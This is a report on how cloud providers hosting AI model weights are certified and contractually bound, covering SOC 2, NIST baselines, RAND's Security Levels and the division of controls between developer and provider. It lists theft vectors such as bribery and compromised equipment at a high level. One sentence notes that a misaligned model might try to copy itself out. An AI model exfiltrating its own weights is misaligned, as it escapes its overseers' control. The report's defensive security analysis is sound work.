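# Security certification and supply-chain obligations for cloud providers hosting sensitive AI model weights

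## Who holds model weights in the cloud, and what a certificate says about them

Companies that develop large AI models rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A trained model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, often sits on machines that another company bought, installed and administers. Outsiders use security certification to check whether that company protects its machines properly. Supply-chain obligations address the same concern about the firms that provide its chips, software, buildings and maintenance staff. Much of the difficulty in applying these certifications and obligations to model weights arises because governments and auditors designed most of them for ordinary business and government data, before many people worried about the theft of AI models.

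### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk on protecting data centers, describes them as massive matrices that developers keep mostly in specialized data centers and sometimes still on researchers' laptops. During training, developers also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so locking down the release copy protects very little if the checkpoints are in ordinary storage.

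Model weights hold the result of everything the developer spent on training, so someone who steals a copy can run the model without that expense. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power to run the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

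A thief running a stolen copy also escapes the controls a developer can apply on its own servers, such as filtering requests, watching for misuse and cutting off customers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that thieves could remove the safeguards trained into the model.

All of this concerns closed weights, which the developer keeps private while selling access to the model. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. RAND leaves such models out of its study because nobody can recall a published model, and guarding one copy is pointless when thousands of others are in circulation. A provider that hosts published weights still has to stop people tampering with them, but it doesn't have to keep them confidential.

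Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of closed weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two statements are compatible because in both leaks the files got out through people the developer had given access to. The public record is thin, and a well-run theft might never appear in it.

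A developer can gather its model weights on a few secured servers, which makes them easier to defend and is why it makes sense to ask for a certificate about those servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which spreads through code, documents and conversation.

### A hypothetical model and its hosts

Suppose a developer has trained a closed model with one trillion parameters, a realistic size, and stores each parameter in one byte. A full copy takes up one terabyte (1 TB), which fits on a portable drive the size of a phone. One cloud provider hosts the model at two sites, in Virginia and Frankfurt. The developer sells access to a US civilian agency, a Pentagon contractor and a German bank, and a different set of rules applies to the same weights for each buyer.

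Four kinds of party stand around that file, and they can reach very different things.

The building operator controls the doors, power and cooling. The cloud provider sometimes owns the building and sometimes leases space from a specialist landlord. The operator's technicians have physical access to the machines, so they could pull out a drive or plug in a device. However, they normally have no login, and an encrypted drive is useless to them without the key.

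The provider owns and runs the servers. Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting* explains that customers specify the computing tasks they want done and the provider carries them out, managing both hardware and software. The provider's administrators work through the management plane, the systems that control servers from outside, including their firmware and remote consoles. Unless special hardware prevents it, an administrator with enough privileges can access a machine's memory while the model is running, when the weights are usually unencrypted.

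Cloud providers also do more than store the weights. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* distinguishes between storage that holds the weights, computing services that load them, identity services that control who can access them, logging services that record what happened, and specialized software that serves the model to users. A flaw in any of these can expose the weights. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let code escape the container meant to isolate it, and it affected customers whichever cloud they used. The same brief warns that newer clouds specializing in AI may lack the mature security teams of the largest providers.

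The developer owns the weights and usually decides which people and programs may read them. If it grants permissions carelessly, any of its engineers may be able to download all the weights without entering the data center. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so the developer can often give staff an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

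The customer has the least reach. The agency, the contractor and the bank send requests and receive answers, and they never hold the file.

### Controls, baselines and overlays

Assessors break "secure" down into controls, which are specific safeguards that somebody can require and check, such as approval by two people before a sensitive command runs. The main catalog of controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually called SP 800-53. It groups controls into families, and they range from visitor records and fire protection to backups and the wiping of discarded disks. Ross (2020) summarizes the catalog and lists foreign intelligence entities among the threats it covers, along with human error and natural disasters.

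Nobody applies the whole catalog, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sorts part of it into three standard sets, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organization separately rates the harm that would result from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (somebody alters the data) and of availability (the system goes down). The highest rating determines the baseline. If the agency in the example rates availability and integrity as low but confidentiality as high, it needs the high baseline.

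That rule works only if the rating takes the model weights into account. An agency that uses the model to draft routine letters will naturally base its rating on the letters, and may give a moderate rating to machines that also hold the weights, the developer's most valuable asset.

Even the high baseline has a gap that matters a great deal for weights. NIST states that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats, its term for skilled and patient attackers such as foreign intelligence services. It expects organizations facing these threats to add controls. All three baselines do require training staff to recognize insider threats, and the moderate and high baselines require organizations to separate duties among staff. None includes two-person approval, which is control AC-3(2) in the catalog.

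Adding the dual authorization control does not settle the matter either, because NIST lets each organization choose which privileged commands require two-person approval (the wording is reprinted in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*). A provider could apply the control only to deleting backups and truthfully report having it, while a single administrator could still copy a checkpoint. Anyone reading an assessment should therefore check which commands the provider listed.

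An overlay is a set of changes that adapts a baseline to a special use, and it is the standard way to fix such gaps for a whole class of systems. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, any community of interest may use one to add, modify or eliminate controls. NIST's definition allows an overlay to be stricter or looser than the original baseline. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the high baseline and documenting what AI hardware requires beyond it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents an overlay for AI data centers that aims at the top of the five Security Levels that RAND defines by the attackers they should stop. An overlay binds a provider only when a law, a contract or a buyer requires it.

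### Reports, certificates and authorizations

People in the trade say that a cloud service "is certified" when they mean any of several different things.

| What the provider can show | Who issues it | Who pays for the assessment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A licensed accounting firm | The provider | Whether the provider's commitments were demanding enough |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The provider | How strong each control is against a given attacker |
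| Government certification | The body that runs the scheme | Usually the provider | Threats that the scheme's baseline omits |
| Authorization to operate | An official of one agency | The agency funds its own review, often relying on tests the provider paid for | Whether anybody else should accept the same risk |

SOC 2 is an audit framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It produces an accountant's report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. In a type 2 report, the fuller version, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly, designed suitable controls and operated them effectively over a stated period. The software company OneTrust (2025) published a typical example. The auditor's opinion was addressed to OneTrust, covered only one product from October 2024 to September 2025, and gave "reasonable assurance"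 that OneTrust had met its own service commitments.

The auditor tests controls against published criteria, but the provider's own commitments and system requirements determine what those controls must achieve. If the provider never committed to stopping its own administrators from reading customers' memory, including any model weights in it, a clean report is not evidence that it stops them.

The scope of a report also matters. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a SOC 2 examination generally covers a system, seldom a whole company, and that management may carve out subcontractors' services. In the example, the provider could hold a clean report for its storage service even if the auditor never tested the landlord's guards in Frankfurt. The report is also restricted to readers who know the system, so the public can rarely check what the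 audit covered.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security, including how it identifies risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility and corrects failures. The organization defines the scope, and an outside certification body audits the result and issues the certificate. BSI's *Position your organization as a trusted partner with SOC 2*, a sales page from a British firm that offers both ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 services, describes the ISO certificate as a simple, clear demonstration of compliance. It says SOC 2 requires a full audit every year and produces a report with far more detail on how controls performed over time. That detail is more useful than simplicity to a buyer worried about a 1 TB file of model weights.

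In a government certification, the scheme sets most of the requirements, rather than the provider. The main American example is FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services. Each agency then decides for itself whether to grant an authorization to operate. NIST describes authorization decisions as "risk acceptance decisions". An official who grants an authorization has reviewed the remaining weaknesses and decided that the agency can accept them. Another agency may review the same evidence and refuse.

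Assessors are paid by the company they assess, which puts real pressure on their independence. Professional rules counter this pressure, and the auditor in another OneTrust report affirms a duty of independence under the AICPA's code of conduct. Audit firms may also have business arrangements with companies that sell SOC 2 software, and AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page directs firms to guidance on the ethical risks. Payment by the provider is a good reason to examine the scope and the tests closely, but it does not prove that the findings are false.

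### How obligations reach a provider

Providers usually seek these assessments because they are obliged to or because they hope to win a sale. How an obligation reaches the provider determines who can enforce it.

Some laws bind the provider directly. The European Union's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for 18 critical sectors, including cloud computing, and applies through each member state's own legislation. The hypothetical provider's Frankfurt site brings it within reach of such rules regardless of its contracts, and a regulator can act against it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will be enforced from 2027, covers the makers of digital products, including some of the firms that sell equipment and software to the provider.

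Other laws apply to the developer and reach the provider through contracts. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Our hypothetical developer owns no infrastructure in Frankfurt, so it can comply only by writing the necessary controls into its agreement with the provider, which must then impose matching terms on its landlord and suppliers. Lawyers call this flow-down. If the developer omits a clause, it is still legally responsible, and the provider may have no obligation to it.

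A cloud provider can either meet a buyer's conditions or give up the sale. US law requires federal agencies to apply a minimum set of SP 800-53 controls to their information systems, and NIST notes that this includes systems that contractors operate on an agency's behalf. The Pentagon contractor and the German bank will have their own conditions, which also come from rules they must follow.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest route. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. They also find that some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. A framework is the developer's promise, and the provider is not a party to it. If the provider's security falls short of what the developer has publicly promised, the developer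 can demand a remedy only when the hosting contract sets the same standard.

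## Deciding how strong the protection must be

Before a developer places model weights with a provider, it has to decide which attackers the hosting must withstand. Ordinary cloud security will usually stop a hobbyist, but stopping a foreign intelligence service is much harder, and trying takes money and research time. A developer that skips this decision will probably get whatever protection the provider already sells, which may be unrelated to the model's value.

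People deciding how strong the protection must be usually use the vocabulary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff at AI companies and insider-threat specialists.

### How RAND built the Security Levels

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

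| Class | Comparable team | Budget, up to | Who might do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
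| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources, for a year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

States appear in both of the last two classes, OC4 and OC5. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer worried about a foreign government therefore has to ask whether its model would be one of that government's few top priorities or one of its 100 or more lower-priority targets.

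OC3 includes attackers as different as criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. An employee has far less money than a syndicate but may already have a login. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, and its measures for this class cover both.

Next, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, which are techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and military takeover. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. They also included some new techniques that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts said states had used in secret.

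For each pairing of vector and class, they then estimated the chance of success on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores from RAND that matter most to a cloud provider:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
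| Finding an additional, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or recruiting somebody inside | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking the physical security of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The 4 for bribery by a criminal syndicate means that one operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of using bribery to get closer to the weights, not of obtaining them. For most vectors, the experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, so a well-defended provider should do better.

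Finally, the researchers defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, so an SL3 system can likely thwart OC3 attackers. To decide which measures each level needs, they looked for the lowest class that scored above 1 on the relevant attack vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3. Breaking hardware first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures against it can wait until SL4. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case one defense fails.

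| Level | Some of the measures it adds | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption where practical | None specified |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, keys held in a key management system, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program | 2 |
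| SL4 | Confidential computing (hardware that isolates data in use from the machine's operator), occasional integrity tests of staff, compliance with FedRAMP High | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything listed for SL1 to SL3. FedRAMP High, the strictest of the main FedRAMP baselines, is only one item on the SL4 list, so a provider cannot claim SL4 on that basis alone.

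### From levels to controls

RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An assessor could make little use of them, because an entry such as "insider threat program" does not specify what the program must contain or how to test it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls adapted from NIST's SP 800-53. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and organizations can introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

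Adapting the NIST catalog has a practical advantage, because providers that sell to the US government already document their controls in its terms. Whoever adapts it can also settle questions that the catalog leaves to each organization, such as which commands need two people's approval. An SL3 version could require that approval for any command that exports a checkpoint.

In the 2024 table, 29 of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC3, so RAND must have changed the scores, the list or the selection rule to arrive at 31. A developer that planned its defenses around the 2024 table should compare it with the newer list.

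The timetable of six to 12 months is plausible because it fits an earlier estimate. When RAND (2024) announced the first study, it named seven priorities, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. It judged that companies could do all seven within a year and that none was yet common. However, both estimates come from the same organization, and a provider that has to renegotiate with a landlord may need longer.

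SL5 has only a partial draft. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues uses the OC5 attacker as its threat model, which is the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

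Version 0.1 of the draft concentrates on measures that a developer must start preparing years before it needs them, such as constructing buildings, procuring hardware and setting up a staff vetting program. It leaves out most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which SL5 also requires, so a provider could implement everything in the draft and still be well short of SL5.

The draft also covers more than theft of weights, the only subject of the 2024 study. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research code and the data that goes into and comes out of a model, and to prevent sabotage as well as copying. They mention that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but leave specific measures against this to later versions.

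Their main use case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose models do most of their valuable work inside the company. The network they describe has no external connections, so it would suit a research program much better than a business that sells model outputs to customers such as banks.

Three open questions could change the whole design. The drafters don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in incoming data, or whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a capable state. If the links can't be secured, large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

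SL5 looks more achievable for running finished models. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technologies are now enough to build SL5 facilities for this narrower purpose. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its conclusion still rests on a design that has not been prototyped.

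### How far to trust the levels

The feasibility scores are expert judgment. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The SL2 list is therefore much better supported than the lists for SL4 and SL5.

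The scores may be too low for states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger based on public cases will miss those attacks.

The number of attackers also matters. When assigning measures to levels, the researchers treated attacks with a score of 1 as infeasible, although that score can mean up to a 20 percent chance of success. If ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of making a certain attack work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. This figure covers only one step of an attack against a lightly defended company, so it greatly overstates the risk of losing the weights from a good provider. Still, a developer with many enemies should not dismiss an attack vector because it scores 1.

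The scores are also more than two years old. The researchers marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly, five of them specific to AI. Weaknesses in the encryption and authentication behind access controls were not among the seven. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a significant threat to encryption, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), though American officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. A developer should reconsider the 2024 score for those weaknesses before relying on it.

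No accredited body certifies a Security Level, which is a larger problem for anyone buying hosting. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in the field, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to test it, second for cost-effectiveness. Both tasks still need to be done. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming, and they disclose that it could profit from these recommendations, but the lack of certification is real. If a provider claims to meet SL3, the developer should find out who tested it, at which sites, and whether they used the short list from 2024 or the 262 controls.

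Existing certificates can't establish a provider's Security Level. Most of them use ratings like government baselines, which are based on the possible harm to a customer rather than the type of attacker, and no formula converts between the two.

### Where developers stand now

The most specific public information about developers' current security levels is a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026. It put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

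Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also describes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level.

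Anthropic's admission about insiders fits a rating slightly below SL3, the level that should stop them. The rating can't be read much more precisely than that, because there is no agreed test for passing SL3. A single rating for a company is also weak evidence about any particular data center. According to ProtoThema, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses multiple layers of protection, including AI tools.

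### Choosing a level

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, RAND's framework shows what an organization would probably need to protect a certain asset from a certain attacker. RAND's researchers do not say which level any given model needs, so the organization has to specify the asset and the attacker itself, then decide whether the protection is worth the cost.

The model's capabilities are the natural place to start. If a thief could use the model only to write advertising copy, the developer would lose revenue and few others would suffer. If the model can find serious flaws in widely used software, much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the developer's security budget. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to choose too low a level of protection. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the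 problem, even though AI companies have strong incentives to protect their property. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

The developer should then consider who would want the model and be able to use it. A state with large data centers gains more from stolen weights than a criminal group that has to rent computers discreetly. AI companies seem to take the threat from states seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they are recruiting from American intelligence agencies, and quotes the head of the security firm Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. The developer should also consider its customers, since a foreign intelligence service has more reason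 to steal a model that a military contractor uses.

However, Rosen says that stronger security would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, as Free Press Journal reports, and these measures could slow the improvement of models. Some experts in the 2024 study insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that copy-resistant interfaces can ease the conflict between security and research.

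A developer can cut costs by protecting different assets at different levels. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research know-how. But a developer can't safely protect two copies of the same weights at different levels, because a thief needs only one of them. Finding a less secure copy is among the easiest methods for a state, according to the scores above.

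RAND generally advises organizations to get one security level working properly before spending heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. However, an organization that must climb several levels within a few years should start the slowest measures early.

### The level for the hypothetical model

Suppose the developer in our example tests its trillion-parameter model and finds that it can discover serious software flaws faster than most professionals. No published model is nearly as capable. Criminals could make money with it immediately, so SL3 is the minimum.

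States would also want the model, more so because the Pentagon contractor uses it. An OC4 operation, with 100 specialists and $10 million, would cost far less than the hundreds of millions spent on training the model. An OC5 operation is harder to justify because the model can't automate AI research and seems unlikely to be among the few targets on which a government would spend $1 billion. The developer therefore chooses SL4 as its target and requires SL3 at both sites before it delivers any weights.

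The developer would have chosen a different level of protection if it had relied on its customers' own ratings. The civilian agency may need only a moderate baseline for its letters, and the German bank will think mainly about its clients' data. If the developer set each site's protection by the rating of the customer it serves, the same 1 TB file could be strongly protected in Virginia but weakly in Frankfurt.

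Frankfurt may be the harder site, because the provider might lease the building. SL4 includes a ban on devices near the servers that store the weights, and the landlord may refuse to enforce it. The developer could then pay for changes or ask the provider to move. It could also serve the bank from Virginia, if the bank's rules allow that. It should not open Frankfurt at SL2, even for a few months, because anyone who copies the weights in that time will still have them after the security improves.

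The developer should write down the attackers it assumed and the facts that would change its mind. If a rival publishes an equally capable model next spring, few people will spend $10 million to steal this one, and SL2 or SL3 may be enough. If the developer's next model can do most of the work of an AI researcher, OC5 becomes a realistic threat, and by then it would be too late to start planning the building.

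## Dividing duties between the developer and the provider

A developer that has chosen SL3 or SL4 can't reach it alone, because the provider controls much of the equipment. The two companies need a written division of controls, which the industry calls shared responsibility. In cloud providers' general version, the provider secures its infrastructure and the customer secures whatever it puts there. That rule is too coarse for model weights, because the customer puts them there but they are held in the memory of machines that the provider's staff administer. Each company could reasonably think that the other is guarding them.

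### Going through the controls

Dividing duties starts with a list of controls, each narrow enough for one team to carry out. "Access control" is too broad because it covers both the developer's engineers asking to read a checkpoint and the provider's administrators opening a server's remote console, and no single team can approve both.

The list could draw on RAND's 262 controls for SL3 or on the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The matrix has 18 domains and separate guidance for each kind of company involved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) makes the provider responsible for designing and enforcing controls in the cloud services it sells. The companion document for developers, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), covers companies that develop, train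 and distribute models.

The matrix works better as a checklist than as a way to divide duties. Its control on independent assessments, A&A-02, requires an audit at least once a year. The control's advice to developers is almost identical to its advice to AI companies in general, and the provider has to meet the same control separately. Each company could therefore pass by auditing only its own part. Under the guidance, a company's assessors should cover the components it is responsible for, but that helps only if someone has already decided which components those are.

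Next, the two companies mark each control as the provider's, the developer's or joint. The useful test is which company can operate the control, even if the other cares more about it. The developer cares a great deal about firmware, for example, but only the provider can update it on rented machines. The joint label is risky because each company may wait for the other to act, so every joint control needs a sentence stating where one company's work stops. For a cap on outgoing traffic, the provider might supply a network that can enforce the cap, while the developer sets the figure and decides who may lift it.

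Each control then needs evidence that the other company can inspect, and that evidence should look different if the control has failed. A policy document is not enough, because it reads the same whether or not anyone follows it. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of providers to examine evidence of actual work, such as scan reports, repair tickets and patch records. But for several software development practices, including security testing, its guidelines also let auditors consider a documented justification when the practice is missing. A developer reading such an audit should therefore find out whether the provider passed by carrying out these practices or by justifying their absence.

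Finally, someone has to check for controls that no one is responsible for. One way is to trace one copy of the weights from the training cluster to the destruction of the last drive, asking at each stage who would notice a theft. Another is to compare the developer's own list of controls with the provider's SOC 2 report, which normally lists the controls that the provider assumes its customers will operate.

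When a server fails, it may write the contents of its memory to a crash file on disk so that an engineer can find the fault, and that file may hold part of the weights. If the developer thinks of the file as the provider's diagnostic data and the provider thinks of it as the customer's data, neither will delete it.

Published lists of controls can have similar gaps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic named six categories of attack on its weights, including physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure, and described ten notable controls. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and privileged cloud logins expire every hour. All ten controls govern Anthropic's own staff, devices, accounts and networks, and none is aimed at a cloud technician who opens a server. The provider therefore has to be responsible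 for stopping that person. Anthropic may have arranged this privately, but an outsider can't tell.

### Three hosting arrangements

The right division depends on what the developer is buying.

When a developer rents bare-metal servers, the provider supplies the building, the servers and the management plane, and the developer installs everything above the firmware. This gives the developer a lot of control but also a lot of work. If its engineers leave a serving program unpatched, the provider may never find out.

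In a managed model service, the provider also runs the serving software, and customers reach the model through the provider's storefront. According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4.6 was available in February 2026 through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The provider takes over most of the daily security work, and far more of its staff and software work close to the weights. The developer may also be unable to see how people use the model. Anthropic sold versions of Claude to national security customers through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds and did not monitor their usage, so any monitoring for misuse had to be done by someone else.

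A developer can instead lease a site and install its own servers, leaving a landlord but no cloud provider. The developer then controls the management plane and takes on all the duties that came with it, from buying hardware safely to destroying failed drives. Companies that run open-weight models themselves face a similar shift. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that these companies may have to supply controls that an AI provider would otherwise handle.

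Suppose the developer in the running example rents bare machines in Virginia and Frankfurt. The table gives a workable division of ten controls and shows who would take over each one under the other two arrangements.

| Control | Rented machines (the example) | Managed service | Leased site | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the doors and log visitors | Provider, through its landlord in Frankfurt | Provider | Landlord | Visitor logs for named days at each site |
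| Screen technicians who handle servers | Provider | Provider | Joint | Number of screened and unscreened staff with access |
| Update firmware and restrict remote consoles | Provider | Provider | Developer | Firmware versions and console login records |
| Patch the operating system and serving software | Developer | Provider | Developer | Scan results with repair dates |
| Require two people to approve an export of weights | Developer | Joint | Developer | Approvals matched against transfer logs |
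| Hold the encryption keys | Developer | Joint | Developer | Record of every use of a key |
| Cap outgoing traffic | Joint | Provider | Developer | A test transfer that the cap should block |
| Watch access logs and respond to alarms | Joint | Joint | Developer | Response time in a staged theft |
| Check that the weights arrived unaltered | Joint | Joint | Developer | Signature check from each server |
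| Destroy failed drives | Provider | Provider | Developer | Serial numbers matched against the inventory |

The entry for Frankfurt's doors does not show that nobody is responsible for enforcing SL4's ban on devices near the servers. The provider relies on its landlord for physical security, and the landlord's contract probably covers the entrance and the corridors. The guards have no instructions about phones, but the provider's technicians assume that the guards search people. Nobody will be responsible for enforcing the ban until one of the two contracts assigns that duty.

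### Duties that begin with the developer

Several laws require the developers of the most capable models to protect the weights, and these duties bind the cloud provider only through the hosting contract.

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "An adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | Applies since August 2, 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026; models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |
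| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 6 | Keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level | Published July 2025; developers sign voluntarily |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | In force since January 1, 2026 |
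| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same duty as California's, after amendments | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific of these. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter must write a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The chapter's appendix lists measures, several of which only a provider can carry out on rented machines. For example, the developer should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, restrict physical access to data centers, and use confidential computing where it is available. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code exempts models less capable than one anybody can download, which fits the earlier advice to relax protection if a rival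 publishes an equally good model.

The AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model. If a hosting contract copies the Act's wording on what "the provider" must do, it may be unclear whether the duty belongs to the developer or to the cloud company.

SB 53 works differently, because California holds a developer to its own published framework. The framework duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe how they secure the weights against "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers a cloud technician whether that person is classed as an insider or an outsider. But the law requires only a description and sets no minimum strength for the security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that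 California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The word "unreleased" is also slightly awkward. It most naturally applies to our hypothetical model's weights, because the developer has not given the file to anyone outside, even though in ordinary speech a model with paying customers has been released. A developer would be unwise to rely on any other reading.

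These laws grew out of the developers' own safety frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks are weak instructions for a provider. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Much of the shortfall is avoidable, since a company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure only the written frameworks, so a company's actual security may be better or worse.

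Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common in developers' safety frameworks. If a contract only requires a provider to "support the developer's safety framework", the people configuring the servers have to interpret that vague language. The provider's duty could also change when the developer revises its framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay about Anthropic's framework, points out that the company has always been able to revise it. The hosting contract should state the required controls, or at least name a dated version of the framework.

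### Who counts as an insider

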